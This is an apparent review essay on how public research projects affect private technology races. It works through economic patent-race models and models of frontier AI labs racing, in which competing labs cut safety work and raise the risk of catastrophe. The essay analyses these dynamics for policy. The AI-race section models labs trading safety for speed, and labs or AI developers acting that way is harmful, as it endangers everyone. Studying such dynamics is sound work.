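# Does a well-funded public research effort speed up or slow down a private technology race?

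## What a public research effort can be, and what it could change in a race

Governments sometimes fund research toward a technology that private firms are also trying to build. In the late 1990s, the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, and the company Celera Genomics both worked on sequencing human DNA. The newest case is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier AI models. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the lab on 2 December. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

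A technology contest is a race when whoever finishes first gets a reward that later finishers get little or none of. This prize may be profit, a patent, market leadership or prestige. A public project that joins a race adds a competitor, and firms afraid of losing may hurry. The project may also give away what the firms had hoped to sell, and then some of them may lose interest. Both reactions make sense, so it is hard to guess which will be stronger. Much depends on how the government takes part and on what "speeding up" means.

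### Four public roles

The Human Genome Project was a public entrant, meaning a publicly funded project that pursues the same goal as private competitors while they continue their own work. Its members had agreed to release their data within 24 hours, whereas Celera, a private competitor, planned to reserve its sequence for paying customers, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

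A public research effort can be a single project that absorbs or replaces the private competitors. Some proposals call for such a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies would oppose a state-run project that shut them out of frontier development, and prefers a partnership in which they can still profit.

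Governments can also supply a facility or dataset that everyone may use. One example is the Protein Data Bank, to which biologists around the world contribute the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Newer examples, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the European Union's EuroHPC, provide computing power for AI research.

Finally, a government can buy a technology or offer a prize for it. In Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the US government backed six COVID-19 vaccine candidates and contracted with companies for doses.

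Suppose that three firms are racing. A public entrant would make four competitors, while merging the firms into a single project would leave one, at least within the country or alliance that sets it up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but finds the effect on racing between the United States and China unclear, because China might respond by speeding up. A shared facility keeps all three firms in the race and lowers their costs, though it may also let in newcomers who could not have afforded to start. A public buyer makes the prize larger, which should speed everyone up, but it also sets the terms. Warp Speed supported vaccines that worked by different mechanisms, and more than one company could win a contract, so a company could finish second and still be rewarded.

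Real programmes mix these roles. The Human Genome Project competed with Celera while publishing data that Celera could use. Asking how public funding affects a race without specifying its role is therefore likely to produce contradictory answers.

### Three outcomes

Speeding up a race can mean that the firms work harder or that the technology arrives sooner. Arrival time is the date the technology first exists, whoever builds it. A public project could drive every firm out of the field and still bring that date forward if its own staff worked quickly enough. It could also make the firms work harder but bring the date forward very little, if the extra effort went into duplicating work.

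Openness describes who can see and use the results, and how soon. Corner-cutting means giving up quality, consent or safety work to finish sooner. Writers on AI often expect a fast race to reduce openness and increase corner-cutting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, links racing to secrecy and to the danger that programmers will loosen restraints on their systems.

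Outside AI, there is good evidence that a race can be fast and its published results open while the quality of the work falls. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied competition among biologists to be first to publish the structure of a protein. They used what scientists knew in advance to predict how many citations each structure would attract, and called this its potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 percent more likely to be in a priority race than those at the 10th. Scientists also completed them more than two months faster, but the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. All of these structures went into the public Protein Data Bank, and since 1999 most journals have required biologists to deposit their data on publication.

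Warp Speed took the opposite approach. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how companies saved time by overlapping the phases of their clinical trials and starting large-scale manufacturing before the trials were over. They still collected safety and antibody data from a small number of people before moving to large trials. The added risk was mostly financial, since a factory that starts early may produce doses of a vaccine that fails.

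Openness also varies with the form of public support. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers with public funding, and papers whose authors had received hardware or supercomputer time, were more likely to rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Papers backed by cloud credits from industry more often relied on closed models. These are associations, and scientists who prefer open models may apply to different funders.

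### Five channels from a public entrant to its rivals

Economists usually ask whether public research spending lowers private research spending (crowding out) or raises it (crowding in). David and Hall (2000) describe in *Heart of Darkness* how either could happen. The mechanisms they describe include most of the ways a public entrant can affect its private rivals, and the rest come from the literature on races.

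A public research effort can most obviously affect a race by adding a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest among frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the main version of the model, each additional lab makes the others less willing to accept a month's delay for the sake of safety, partly because there is one more rival whose share of the prize they could take. This added competition encourages labs to move faster and cut corners. The size of the effect should depend on whether the public project can win the prize. If the prize is a market and the public project has nothing to sell, it competes with the firms mainly for prestige.

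Publication works against this by reducing what a firm can earn from winning. David and Hall point out that firms may move their applied research away from areas where they expect public results to reach their competitors, since a product that anyone can copy earns little. The US National Institutes of Health tried to use this effect deliberately in the mid-1990s, when a company was trying to patent fragments of gene sequences. The agency pursued its own research and patents to forestall private claims. In general, the prospect of lower earnings slows firms down and gives them less reason to cut corners. But a firm that can still secure a patent before the public results come out has a deadline, so for a while it may work faster than it would have without the public project.

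Gan analyzes the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings on AI capabilities at once. No lab can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. A single public entrant achieves much less, because its private rivals can read everything it publishes while keeping their own findings secret.

The third channel is free knowledge, which lowers rivals' costs. This is a spillover, a benefit from research that reaches people who didn't pay for it. It usually makes firms faster. It can also raise their spending, because a firm needs its own researchers to understand and use what public scientists discover, and firms that foresee a race have reason to hire them early. But David and Hall also describe firms that cut their long-term research because they expect the government to do it. Private spending then falls, but the technology may arrive no later, since the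 work is being done elsewhere.

Public and private projects also bid for the same people and equipment. David and Hall model the market for researchers with three equations. The total number of researchers is fixed and split between private and public projects, $L = L_P + L_G$. The public budget pays the public researchers at the going wage, $G = wL_G$. The wage equals what the last researcher hired is worth to private firms, $w = f(L_P)$, and this value falls as firms hire more people. If $G$ rises, the wage must rise and the number of private researchers must fall, so in the short run this competition slows the firms.

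Private research spending, $wL_P$, can rise or fall when a public project hires researchers away from firms. Suppose 1,000 private researchers earn 100,000 dollars each, and a public project hires 100 of them, after which the wage rises to 115,000 dollars. Private spending rises from 100 million dollars to 103.5 million. Someone who saw only the spending figures would conclude that the project had crowded in private research, even though firms now employ a tenth fewer researchers.

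Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government spending on research and development (R&D) significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Pay also rose at firms that received no federal support, which displaced some of their research. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the policy's effectiveness may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Over a longer period the effect can reverse, because high pay draws students into the field and they remain available to firms after the public programme has shrunk.

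The last channel is the signal that a goal is reachable and important. A government that pays for research into a technology may later subsidise its use, and firms that expect this will invest now. David and Hall give the example of solar power and methanol fuel, where public research in the 1970s stimulated private work. Signals reach foreign governments too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that starts racing because it expects its opponent to race may cause the opponent to do so. Such signals tend to speed up a race, and may do so from the day the public project is announced.

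Economists have mostly treated crowding out as a policy failure because they think firms do too little research to begin with. David and Hall question this for races. When firms spend heavily to finish slightly ahead of one another, some of that spending may be worth more to the firm than to society, so losing it need not be bad. But evidence for such over-investment was thin, and where it does occur, David and Hall would rather change the payoffs, for instance by weakening intellectual property protection, than aim public research at the firms concerned. The point still matters to anyone worried about corner-cutting, because a fall in private spending may mean that the race has become less intense.

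### The counterfactual problem

Saying that a public project sped up a race means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the project, a counterfactual that nobody can observe. In the genome race, for example, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding for the Sanger Centre's part of the public project within days of Celera's launch. The trust was already considering a request for more money, so it is unclear how much the launch influenced its decision. The public project finished two years ahead of schedule, and yourgenome reports that people still disagree about whether Celera was the reason.

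A detailed case history can establish who knew what and when, and sometimes why they acted. This helps rule out explanations that get the order of events wrong. But it cannot show how the race would have gone without one of the participants, and few races have had both a serious public entrant and serious private rivals.

Statistical studies use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the public funding, and their value depends on how good the comparison is. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed some thirty diverse studies. The more careful ones leaned toward crowding in, but the reviewers considered the question unsettled because none of the results came from a properly designed, controlled experiment. When a field suddenly looks promising, public and private spending on it rise together even if neither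 influences the other. Most of the studies also concern firms that did research under government contract, and the behaviour of these suppliers is weak evidence of how a firm reacts when the government becomes its rival.

Hill and Stein had a better comparison. Their main result, that work on important proteins is lower quality, might reflect the difficulty of studying those proteins rather than racing. So they looked at structural genomics groups, federally funded scientists whose task is to cover many kinds of protein and who care less about being first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall with importance as steeply for these groups as for other scientists, but it fell less steeply. This is fairly strong evidence that racing lowers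 quality, and it suggests that public scientists cut fewer corners when their jobs do not depend on being first. The comparison does not show how private rivals would respond to such scientists.

In a model, an economist can avoid the counterfactual problem by computing the outcome with and without a given lab, but the answer follows from the model's assumptions. Gan, for example, assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capabilities research, and then sets the strength of the contest to reproduce that figure. Gan states that the paper's numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Such a model can show which assumption a conclusion depends on and expose inconsistent arguments, but it cannot measure how hard real labs are racing.

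A public project to build AGI would have no precedent, so judgments about it rest largely on expert argument, which can raise considerations that no dataset contains. Forethought, for example, notes that a faster American project might race less, because a large lead would give it time to slow down later. But argument alone gives no way to weigh that possibility against the chance that China also speeds up, and Forethought itself finds it "very unclear" whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad.

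## Economic models of a research race with a public competitor

Economists first studied races between public and private researchers by taking a model of rival firms and changing one firm's goal. In some of these models the public competitor makes the race less intense, and in others it leads everyone to work harder. Most of the disagreement comes from small differences in assumptions, so this section begins with the original model, in which all the competitors are private firms.

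### The patent race

Most of this work goes back to Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). In its model, identical firms compete for a prize that goes entirely to the first to succeed. A firm that invests an amount $x$ gets a success rate $h(x)$, which is its chance per unit of time of finishing in the next moment if nobody has finished yet. A firm with a rate of 0.2 per year would take five years on average. The firms' rates add up, so two such firms would produce a first success after two and a half years on average, with each equally likely to win. Beyond some point, each extra dollar raises the rate by less than the one before. The rate does not depend on how long a firm has been working, so no firm is ever ahead or behind.

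A firm that invests more brings the technology forward, which benefits society. It also becomes more likely to take the prize from a rival that would have finished slightly later, and society gains nothing from that. Loury found that each firm therefore invests more than is best for society, leaving aside any social benefit beyond the prize. If research has economies of scale at first, too many firms also enter the race.

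In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the start. Adding a firm makes each one invest less, but the first success still comes sooner because there are more firms. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulate the model so that firms keep paying until the race ends, as they would with wages. In their version, adding a rival makes each firm spend more.

The reason is easiest to see from what a place in the race is worth. Leaving out a fixed cost of entry, it is

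$$v = \frac{V h(x) - x}{h(x) + a + r}$$

where $V$ is the prize, $x$ is now spending per year, $a$ is the rivals' combined rate of success and $r$ is the interest rate. The firm does best when $h'(x)(V - v) = 1$, which means that the last dollar of spending buys exactly a dollar's worth of success. Success is worth $V - v$ and not the full $V$, because a firm that wins gives up its place in an unfinished race. A faster rival makes that place less valuable. Winning now is then a bigger improvement on waiting, and the firm spends more to achieve it.

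### Replacing a private firm with a public one

*Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, working paper 1991, journal article 1993) models a research race in which a public firm that maximises social welfare replaces one of two private firms. Both competitors then invest less than two private firms would. The technology arrives later on average, but welfare is higher because the firms duplicate less work.

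Naseem (2002), in *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D*, describes a race in which a public and a private firm both keep paying for research until one wins, as in Lee and Wilde. The public firm does not care which firm wins, and it counts the private firm's costs as well as its own. It therefore has little reason to spend heavily if the private firm is likely to succeed soon. The private firm then faces a slower rival and spends less too.

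To illustrate a more general version of the model, Naseem uses a prize that pays 100 a year forever, an interest rate of 10 percent and a success rate of $h(x) = x/(1+x)$ for a project that spends $x$ a year. Two private firms then each spend 22.1 a year, more than three times the socially best amount of about 6.9. If a public firm replaces one of them, it spends 7.2 and the remaining private firm spends 21.7. Total spending falls by about 35 percent, while the average wait for the technology grows only from 6.3 months to 6.5. The delay is short partly because the formula caps each project's rate at one success per year, so most of the spending that was cut had added very little speed.

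Welfare in this model is the value of the technology minus the cost of the research. The model includes no benefit from delay itself, such as time for safety work, so delay would affect welfare differently in models of races with a shared danger.

Even a public body that wants only to maximise welfare can spend too much on R&D. In *R&D competition between public and private sectors*, Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006) let a public institute and a private firm each choose how big an innovation to aim for. According to Poyago-Theotoky's survey *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (2024), the institute aims for too small an innovation and spends more than is socially best, though Ishibashi and Matsumura still argue against privatising it. *Public regulation of R&D racings* (Bontems and Vercammen, 2006) notes that this model and Delbono and Denicolò's both assume that society gains the same amount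 whoever wins and that the winner captures all of this gain.

Delbono and Denicolò's model suggests how a well-intentioned public firm can overspend. The public firm chooses its best response to the private firm's spending. If it could commit in advance to spending slightly less, the private firm would also spend less, and society would gain because the private firm was spending too much. A similar lack of commitment may explain part of Ishibashi and Matsumura's result. The finding of overspending also depends on the assumption that nobody else benefits from the research. If others can build on it, a budget that looks excessive in this model may be too small.

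### A worked example with spillovers

Bontems and Vercammen add such benefits in a conference draft that they call very preliminary, but a reader can check the algebra by hand.

Each side chooses a chance of success $x$, which costs $x^2/2$. The prize is 0.5, and if both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets it. A private firm $i$ facing a rival $j$ therefore wins with probability $x_i(1 - x_j/2)$, since it wins whenever it succeeds alone and half the time when both succeed. A small increase in $x_i$ brings in $0.5(1 - x_j/2)$ and costs $x_i$, so the firm's best choice is

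$$x_i = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{x_j}{2}\right)$$

This is the firm's reaction function, its best response to each choice the rival might make. Two private firms in the same position choose the same $x$, which gives $x = 0.5 - 0.25x$, or 0.40 each. Both fail with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so the technology has a 64 percent chance of arriving.

Now replace one firm with a public one, and let society gain $s$ times the prize when either side succeeds. The public firm's effort matters to society only when the private firm fails, because otherwise the technology exists anyway. Its reaction function is

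$$x_g = 0.5\,s\,(1 - x_f)$$

where $x_g$ is the public choice and $x_f$ the private one. Without spillovers, $s = 1$. Putting the private firm's reaction function into the public one gives $x_g = 0.25 + 0.125x_g$, so the public firm chooses 0.29 and the private firm 0.43. The chance of success falls to 59 percent. If society gains twice the prize, $s = 2$ and the same step gives $x_g = 0.5 + 0.25x_g$. The public firm now chooses 0.67, the private firm chooses 0.33, and the chance of success rises to 78 percent.

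The effect changes sign because public and private firms value ties and spillovers differently. A private firm counts half the ties as wins, which makes it try harder than society would like. The public firm ignores ties but counts the benefit to everyone else. Against a rival who chooses 0.40, these differences cancel when the spillover measure $s$ satisfies $s(1 - 0.4) = 1 - 0.2$, or $s = 1.33$. The public firm tries harder than a private firm would if $s$ is above that value, and less hard if it is below. The general threshold is $2/(2 - \text{prize})$, so a larger prize means that spillovers must be larger before a public firm speeds up the race.

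In this example, the private firm raises its effort from 0.40 to 0.43 when a cautious public firm replaces its rival, whereas in Delbono and Denicolò's model it slows down. The results differ because the firms pay at different times. In Bontems and Vercammen's model, the firm commits its effort once, as it might by building a laboratory, and a weaker rival makes that investment more likely to pay off. In Delbono and Denicolò's model, the firm pays month by month and can take its time if its rival is slow. Real firms have both kinds of cost, so the theory alone doesn't predict how they will react.

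A government that cares only about speed could use a tax or subsidy instead of a public firm. In the example without spillovers, a 20 percent tax on the prize would lead two private firms to choose an effort of 0.33 each, the social optimum. The public firm recovers only about half of the welfare lost through racing, because it leaves the work unevenly divided and each additional unit of effort costs a firm more than the last. With $s = 2$, a subsidy of one third would bring both private firms to the optimum of 0.50.

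According to Bontems and Vercammen, the main advantage of the public firm is that it sells at cost if it wins. A private winner may charge a monopoly price, which a tax or subsidy on research cannot correct. Society therefore gains more from a public victory. If it gains twice the prize when the public firm wins but only one and a half times the prize when the private firm wins, the public firm chooses a 72 percent chance of success and the private firm 32 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 81 percent.

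### When the public project is an extra competitor

In all these results, a public firm replaces a private one, whereas a public entrant such as the Human Genome Project adds a competitor. Solving Delbono and Denicolò's model for different sets of competitors, again using Naseem's numbers, can show how much this difference matters.

| Competitors | Yearly spending of each private firm | Yearly public spending | Average wait |
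|---|---|---|---|
| One private firm | 9.4 | none | 13.3 months |
| Two private firms | 22.1 | none | 6.3 months |
| One private firm and one public | 21.7 | 7.2 | 6.5 months |
| Two private firms and one public | 25.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 months |

If a public project joins a race between two private firms, each firm raises its spending by about 13 percent and the technology arrives two months sooner. A third private firm would have had nearly the same effect, raising the other two firms' spending to 25.2. The public competitor is more restrained than a private one, but its rivals still spend more because it could end the race at any moment.

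A race between one private firm and one public firm is slower than a race between two private firms, but faster than research by a single private firm. With a public rival, the single firm more than doubles its spending, and the wait for the innovation falls by half. Anyone who cites Delbono and Denicolò as evidence that public research slows a race is assuming that a second private firm would otherwise have taken the public firm's place.

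In Bontems and Vercammen's model, an extra competitor raises the overall chance of success but discourages the private firms. Suppose a public project joins two private firms and ties are settled at random. Without spillovers, each private firm lowers its own chance of success from 40 to 37 percent, the public project chooses 20 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 64 to 68 percent. If society gains twice the prize, the private firms choose 33 percent each and the public project 45 percent, for an overall chance of 75 percent. That is slightly less than the 78 percent when the public firm replaces a private one, because the public project makes less effort when it can rely on two other teams.

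In both models, an extra public entrant makes the technology arrive sooner, but its effect on how hard private firms work depends on when they pay for their research. The size of the gain is less certain. In Naseem's formula, adding projects helps more than enlarging them, because no project can exceed its maximum rate, and the calculations leave out the fixed cost of setting up another laboratory. They also assume that public scientists are as capable as private ones and that the public effort does not hire scientists away from private firms.

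Over time, a public project may replace a private competitor instead of adding one to the race. Loury showed that each new competitor lowers the profit a firm can expect, so a public entrant may lead the least committed firm to leave, or a newcomer to stay out. Huang, Lai and Peretto (2025), in *Public R&D, private R&D and growth*, allow for such entry and exit, though they model a whole economy rather than a race for one prize. In their model, more public research takes workers away from private firms, which can reduce each firm's research in the short run. Eventually the number of firms adjusts, and those that remain do more research because they benefit from public knowledge and contact with public scientists. When they fitted the model to the United States and halved public research, long-run growth in income per person fell from 2 percent a year to 1.44 percent. A race model ends with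 the first success and leaves out these later benefits, which may be the best reason for a public project.

### When the public project publishes its results

In the models so far, the private firm loses the prize if the public effort wins the race, but a public success does the firm no harm if the firm patents first. Free publication, however, can eliminate the prize even for a firm that finished first.

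If we adapt Bontems and Vercammen's example so that the private firm earns nothing whenever the public side also succeeds, the firm's reaction function becomes $x_f = 0.5(1 - x_g)$. Without spillovers, both sides choose 0.33 and the chance of success is 56 percent, the same social optimum that the tax achieved. The firm's interests now match society's because it no longer profits from being slightly ahead of someone who would have succeeded anyway.

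With large spillovers, free publication removes an incentive that society would benefit from strengthening. At $s = 2$ the private firm gives up and the public project does all the work. This does no harm in the model because the public project is just as efficient and has as much money as it wants, so it can finish the work alone. But if research costs the public side twice as much, both sides choose 0.33, and the chance of success is 56 percent, compared with 64 percent for two private firms.

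Publication may also leave a losing firm with something to sell. *Research-and-Development Competition in a Mixed Duopoly under Uncertainty and Easy Imitation* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1998) models a race in which copying is easy. Private firms then do too little research because each would like the other to pay for it, and a public firm helps by investing more than its private rival. Naseem connects this model to Delbono and Denicolò's by letting the private firm keep a share $\alpha$ of the prize if the public firm wins. When the public firm speeds up, the private firm also speeds up if $\alpha = 0$, but slows down if $\alpha = 1$ because it can wait and copy. With Naseem's numbers, the reaction reverses at about $\alpha = 0.89$, so a faster public project slows the firm only when copying is almost as good as winning. With complete copying, the firm's spending falls from 21.7 a year to 6.6, and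 the average wait rises from 6.5 months to 6.9.

The result is less clear if a firm needs its own researchers to make use of public work. Naseem shows that the firm may then spend more as public research grows. The firm also does more research if the public project shares findings during the race. A public project that releases data as it goes may therefore speed up its rivals for months before its final result reduces what they can earn.

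*Disclosure of R&D knowledge in a mixed duopoly* (2020) models a public firm and a private firm that each decide how much of their research knowledge to reveal. It finds that the public firm discloses everything and the private firm nothing, even if the private firm is foreign-owned, as long as the two firms set their research budgets independently.

Patent law provides another reason to publish. An inventor can patent only what is new and not obvious in light of earlier public knowledge. A competitor that has fallen behind can therefore publish partial results so that the leader's next step no longer qualifies for a patent and the race continues. Legal scholars call this strategic disclosure. A public project gives up little revenue by doing this, since it wasn't going to sell the results anyway. The leader then has to achieve more before it can file, which delays the patent, but it may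 also hurry to file before the next release. The models above cannot show which effect is stronger, because competitors in them succeed in a single step and so never take the lead or have partial results to publish.

The prize may also grow with the research. Naseem models a contest like the one over the human genome, in which effort spent on winning makes the next stage of research cheaper. A public and a private competitor can then do more research in total than two private firms. Naseem's conditions for this result include weak patent protection, which would let the loser of a private race earn about as much as the winner. Two private firms would have little reason to race, while the public competitor would still care about the benefits to everyone else.

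### Public managers who want to win

In Delbono and Denicolò's model, a public firm slows the race because it values a private firm's success as much as its own. Few managers of large research projects are likely to feel that way, since their reputation and next budget may depend on finishing first.

In the worked example, public managers who value victory at 0.5, the same as the commercial prize, and ignore everything else behave exactly like a private firm. Both sides choose an effort of 0.40, and the calming effect disappears. If the managers value victory at 0.8, they choose 0.67 and the private firm chooses 0.33, just as a welfare-maximising public firm and its rival would if society gained twice the prize. An observer could not tell from the effort alone whether the managers were serving the public or their own pride. If the motive is pride and there are no spillovers, the value of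 the technology minus the cost of research is 0.11, compared with 0.16 for two private firms.

The usual results also don't hold when the public firm has other goals. Poyago-Theotoky describes a model by the economist Nett in which a public firm tries to sell as much as possible without making a loss. The private firm responds by investing more in research to cut its production costs, and Naseem notes that welfare can be lower than with two private firms. In some models of ordinary product markets, Poyago-Theotoky reports, society does better if public managers care partly about profit instead of only about welfare, because this changes how private firms respond. The same is true to a very small degree in the worked example, where a public manager who chose 0.31 instead of 0.29 would raise welfare because the private firm would reduce its effort a little.

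A public project may also serve only its own country. Poyago-Theotoky's survey includes models of trade in which each public firm maximises the welfare of its domestic economy. If the private rival in the worked example is foreign and its victory brings no benefit at home, a public project that maximises domestic welfare gives no weight to that victory. Without spillovers, its reaction function then becomes identical to a private firm's, and it chooses 0.40, as the firm it replaced did.

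## Models of an AI race in which haste raises the risk of disaster

In patent-race models, society loses when a technology arrives later, and the only offsetting benefit is the money saved on research. Models of AI races add the danger that a hurried project will cause a disaster, which would also harm its competitors. A public project that slows such a race could therefore be worth far more than the research money it saves. But a public project could do serious harm if private firms hurry to beat it.

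### A race that rewards corner-cutting

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so extra safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

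A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the losing team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when $e = 0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. If one of $n$ teams lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. The cut also does harm if the team would have won anyway, which has probability $1/n$. The gain and harm balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, and if that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so its cut is less likely to do harm and it takes less care.

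Information makes matters worse. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows. It chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability over the runner-up, because with any more caution the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The formulas give these risks of disaster for $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$:

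| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

If a public project entered a race between two private teams and behaved as they do, the race would move from the two-team column to the three-team column. As an exception, more teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skipped precautions. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

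The original model has no public team, but under its rules, one with good intentions could be drawn into cutting safety. Suppose a public team that does not care who wins leads a private team by 0.1, both know this, and the private team's enmity is 1. If the public team were fully cautious, the private team could win with a safety level just below 0.9. The public team would rather win with slightly less caution than let that happen, so the private team would cut its safety further. This continues until the public team wins with a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent risk of disaster. If the public team could bind itself to full caution and accept defeat, the risk would be about 10 percent.

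### What makes frontier labs hurry

In Gan's model, labs race through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. A lab that devotes 25 percent to capability research instead of 50 reaches the end of this period in 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the lab's computing power keeps growing.

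In Gan's model, using a capable AI model and training a stronger one both carry a risk of catastrophe. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both risks. A slower lab has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risk at that level. With the baseline numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the longer exposure raises it, so delay makes catastrophe less likely.

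Lab $n$ chooses its research share to maximise

$$U_n = e^{-\bar{H}} \times e^{-rT_n} \times (B + p_n\Pi)$$

The first factor is the probability that none of the $N$ labs causes a catastrophe, since one catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake. Each lab's research share determines how much danger accumulates along its path, and $\bar{H}$ is the average of these amounts over all the labs. Taking an average keeps total danger at a given pace the same however many labs there are. The second factor discounts the payoff at a monthly rate $r$ until the lab arrives at time $T_n$. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets $B$, plus a prize $\Pi$ if it wins commercial leadership, which happens with probability

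$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{e^{-\kappa T_1} + \dots + e^{-\kappa T_N}}$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival helps. At the baseline value of 0.075 per month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Only differences in arrival time count, so if every lab finished a month earlier, nobody's odds would change.

When all labs race at the same pace, that pace satisfies

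$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

$V$, the value of a month, is how much one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A lab that arrives a month earlier gains $r$ from discounting and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ from better odds. It counts only $V/N$ of the added danger, because it is responsible for one $N$th of the total. Setting the gain equal to the danger it counts and multiplying by $N$ gives the condition.

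The right-hand side is the hurdle, the least danger that another month of delay must remove for a lab to accept it. With three labs, $r = 0.25$ percent and $\pi = 0.5$, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent per month. If one rule set the same research share for all three, one of them would win the prize whatever the pace, and they would take all of the danger into account. Their hurdle would then be $r$, which is 33 times lower.

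| Arrangement | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The whole three-lab row is an input. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other rows follow from the model if that scenario is right. If the risk with three racing labs were 25 percent instead, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, and the racing hurdle would be about seven times the coordinated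 one.

The effect of extra labs also depends on how the model assigns danger. When Gan gives each lab its own fixed level of danger, competitive pressure is strongest with three labs, and research shares can fall as more join. Total risk still rises with each added lab, at least up to five, the most Gan calculated.

The labs hurry because they are competing for a prize and because each ignores the danger its research poses to the others. If a lottery decided who won the prize, so that speed gave no advantage, three labs would devote only 0.33 percent of their computing power to research, and the risk of disaster would be 12 percent. If they competed for the prize but each took into account all the danger from its own research, they would devote 3.1 percent, and the risk would be 33 percent. They devote 50 percent only when both causes are present.

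Both problems disappear under ideal open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead. A lab's research also brings every lab's arrival forward by the same proportion as it raises everyone's danger, so the lab weighs the two as it would under a common rule and slows to the coordinated pace. Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this ideal: a delayed release gives the publishing lab a head start, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish.

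Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a rule binding all three. If one lab commits to the coordinated share of 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction from a rule binding all three. If one lab limits itself to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

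When one lab slows slightly, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But in a crowded field, a lab also gains more from each further month of lead as its odds improve, which is a reason to speed up. Let $\Pi$ be the prize, $B$ the value of finishing without it, and $N$ the number of labs. Near an even race, rivals slow down if $\Pi/B > N(N-2)$ and speed up if $\Pi/B$ is smaller. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With four, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times $B$. Gan's baseline of three labs and $\Pi = 3B$ is on the boundary, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on its rivals, but a large one slows them.

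### Three kinds of public lab

Gan's paper has no public lab, so the cases below are an application of its equations.

A secretive public lab that wants the prize as much as a company does is another racer. If it joins a race among three private labs, each lab's research share rises from 50 to 95 percent and the risk of disaster rises from 75 to 81 percent. If it joins a race between two, the risk rises from 53 to 75 percent. A single project that absorbed all the labs would have no rivals and could choose the coordinated pace, provided no foreign lab was competing for the same prize.

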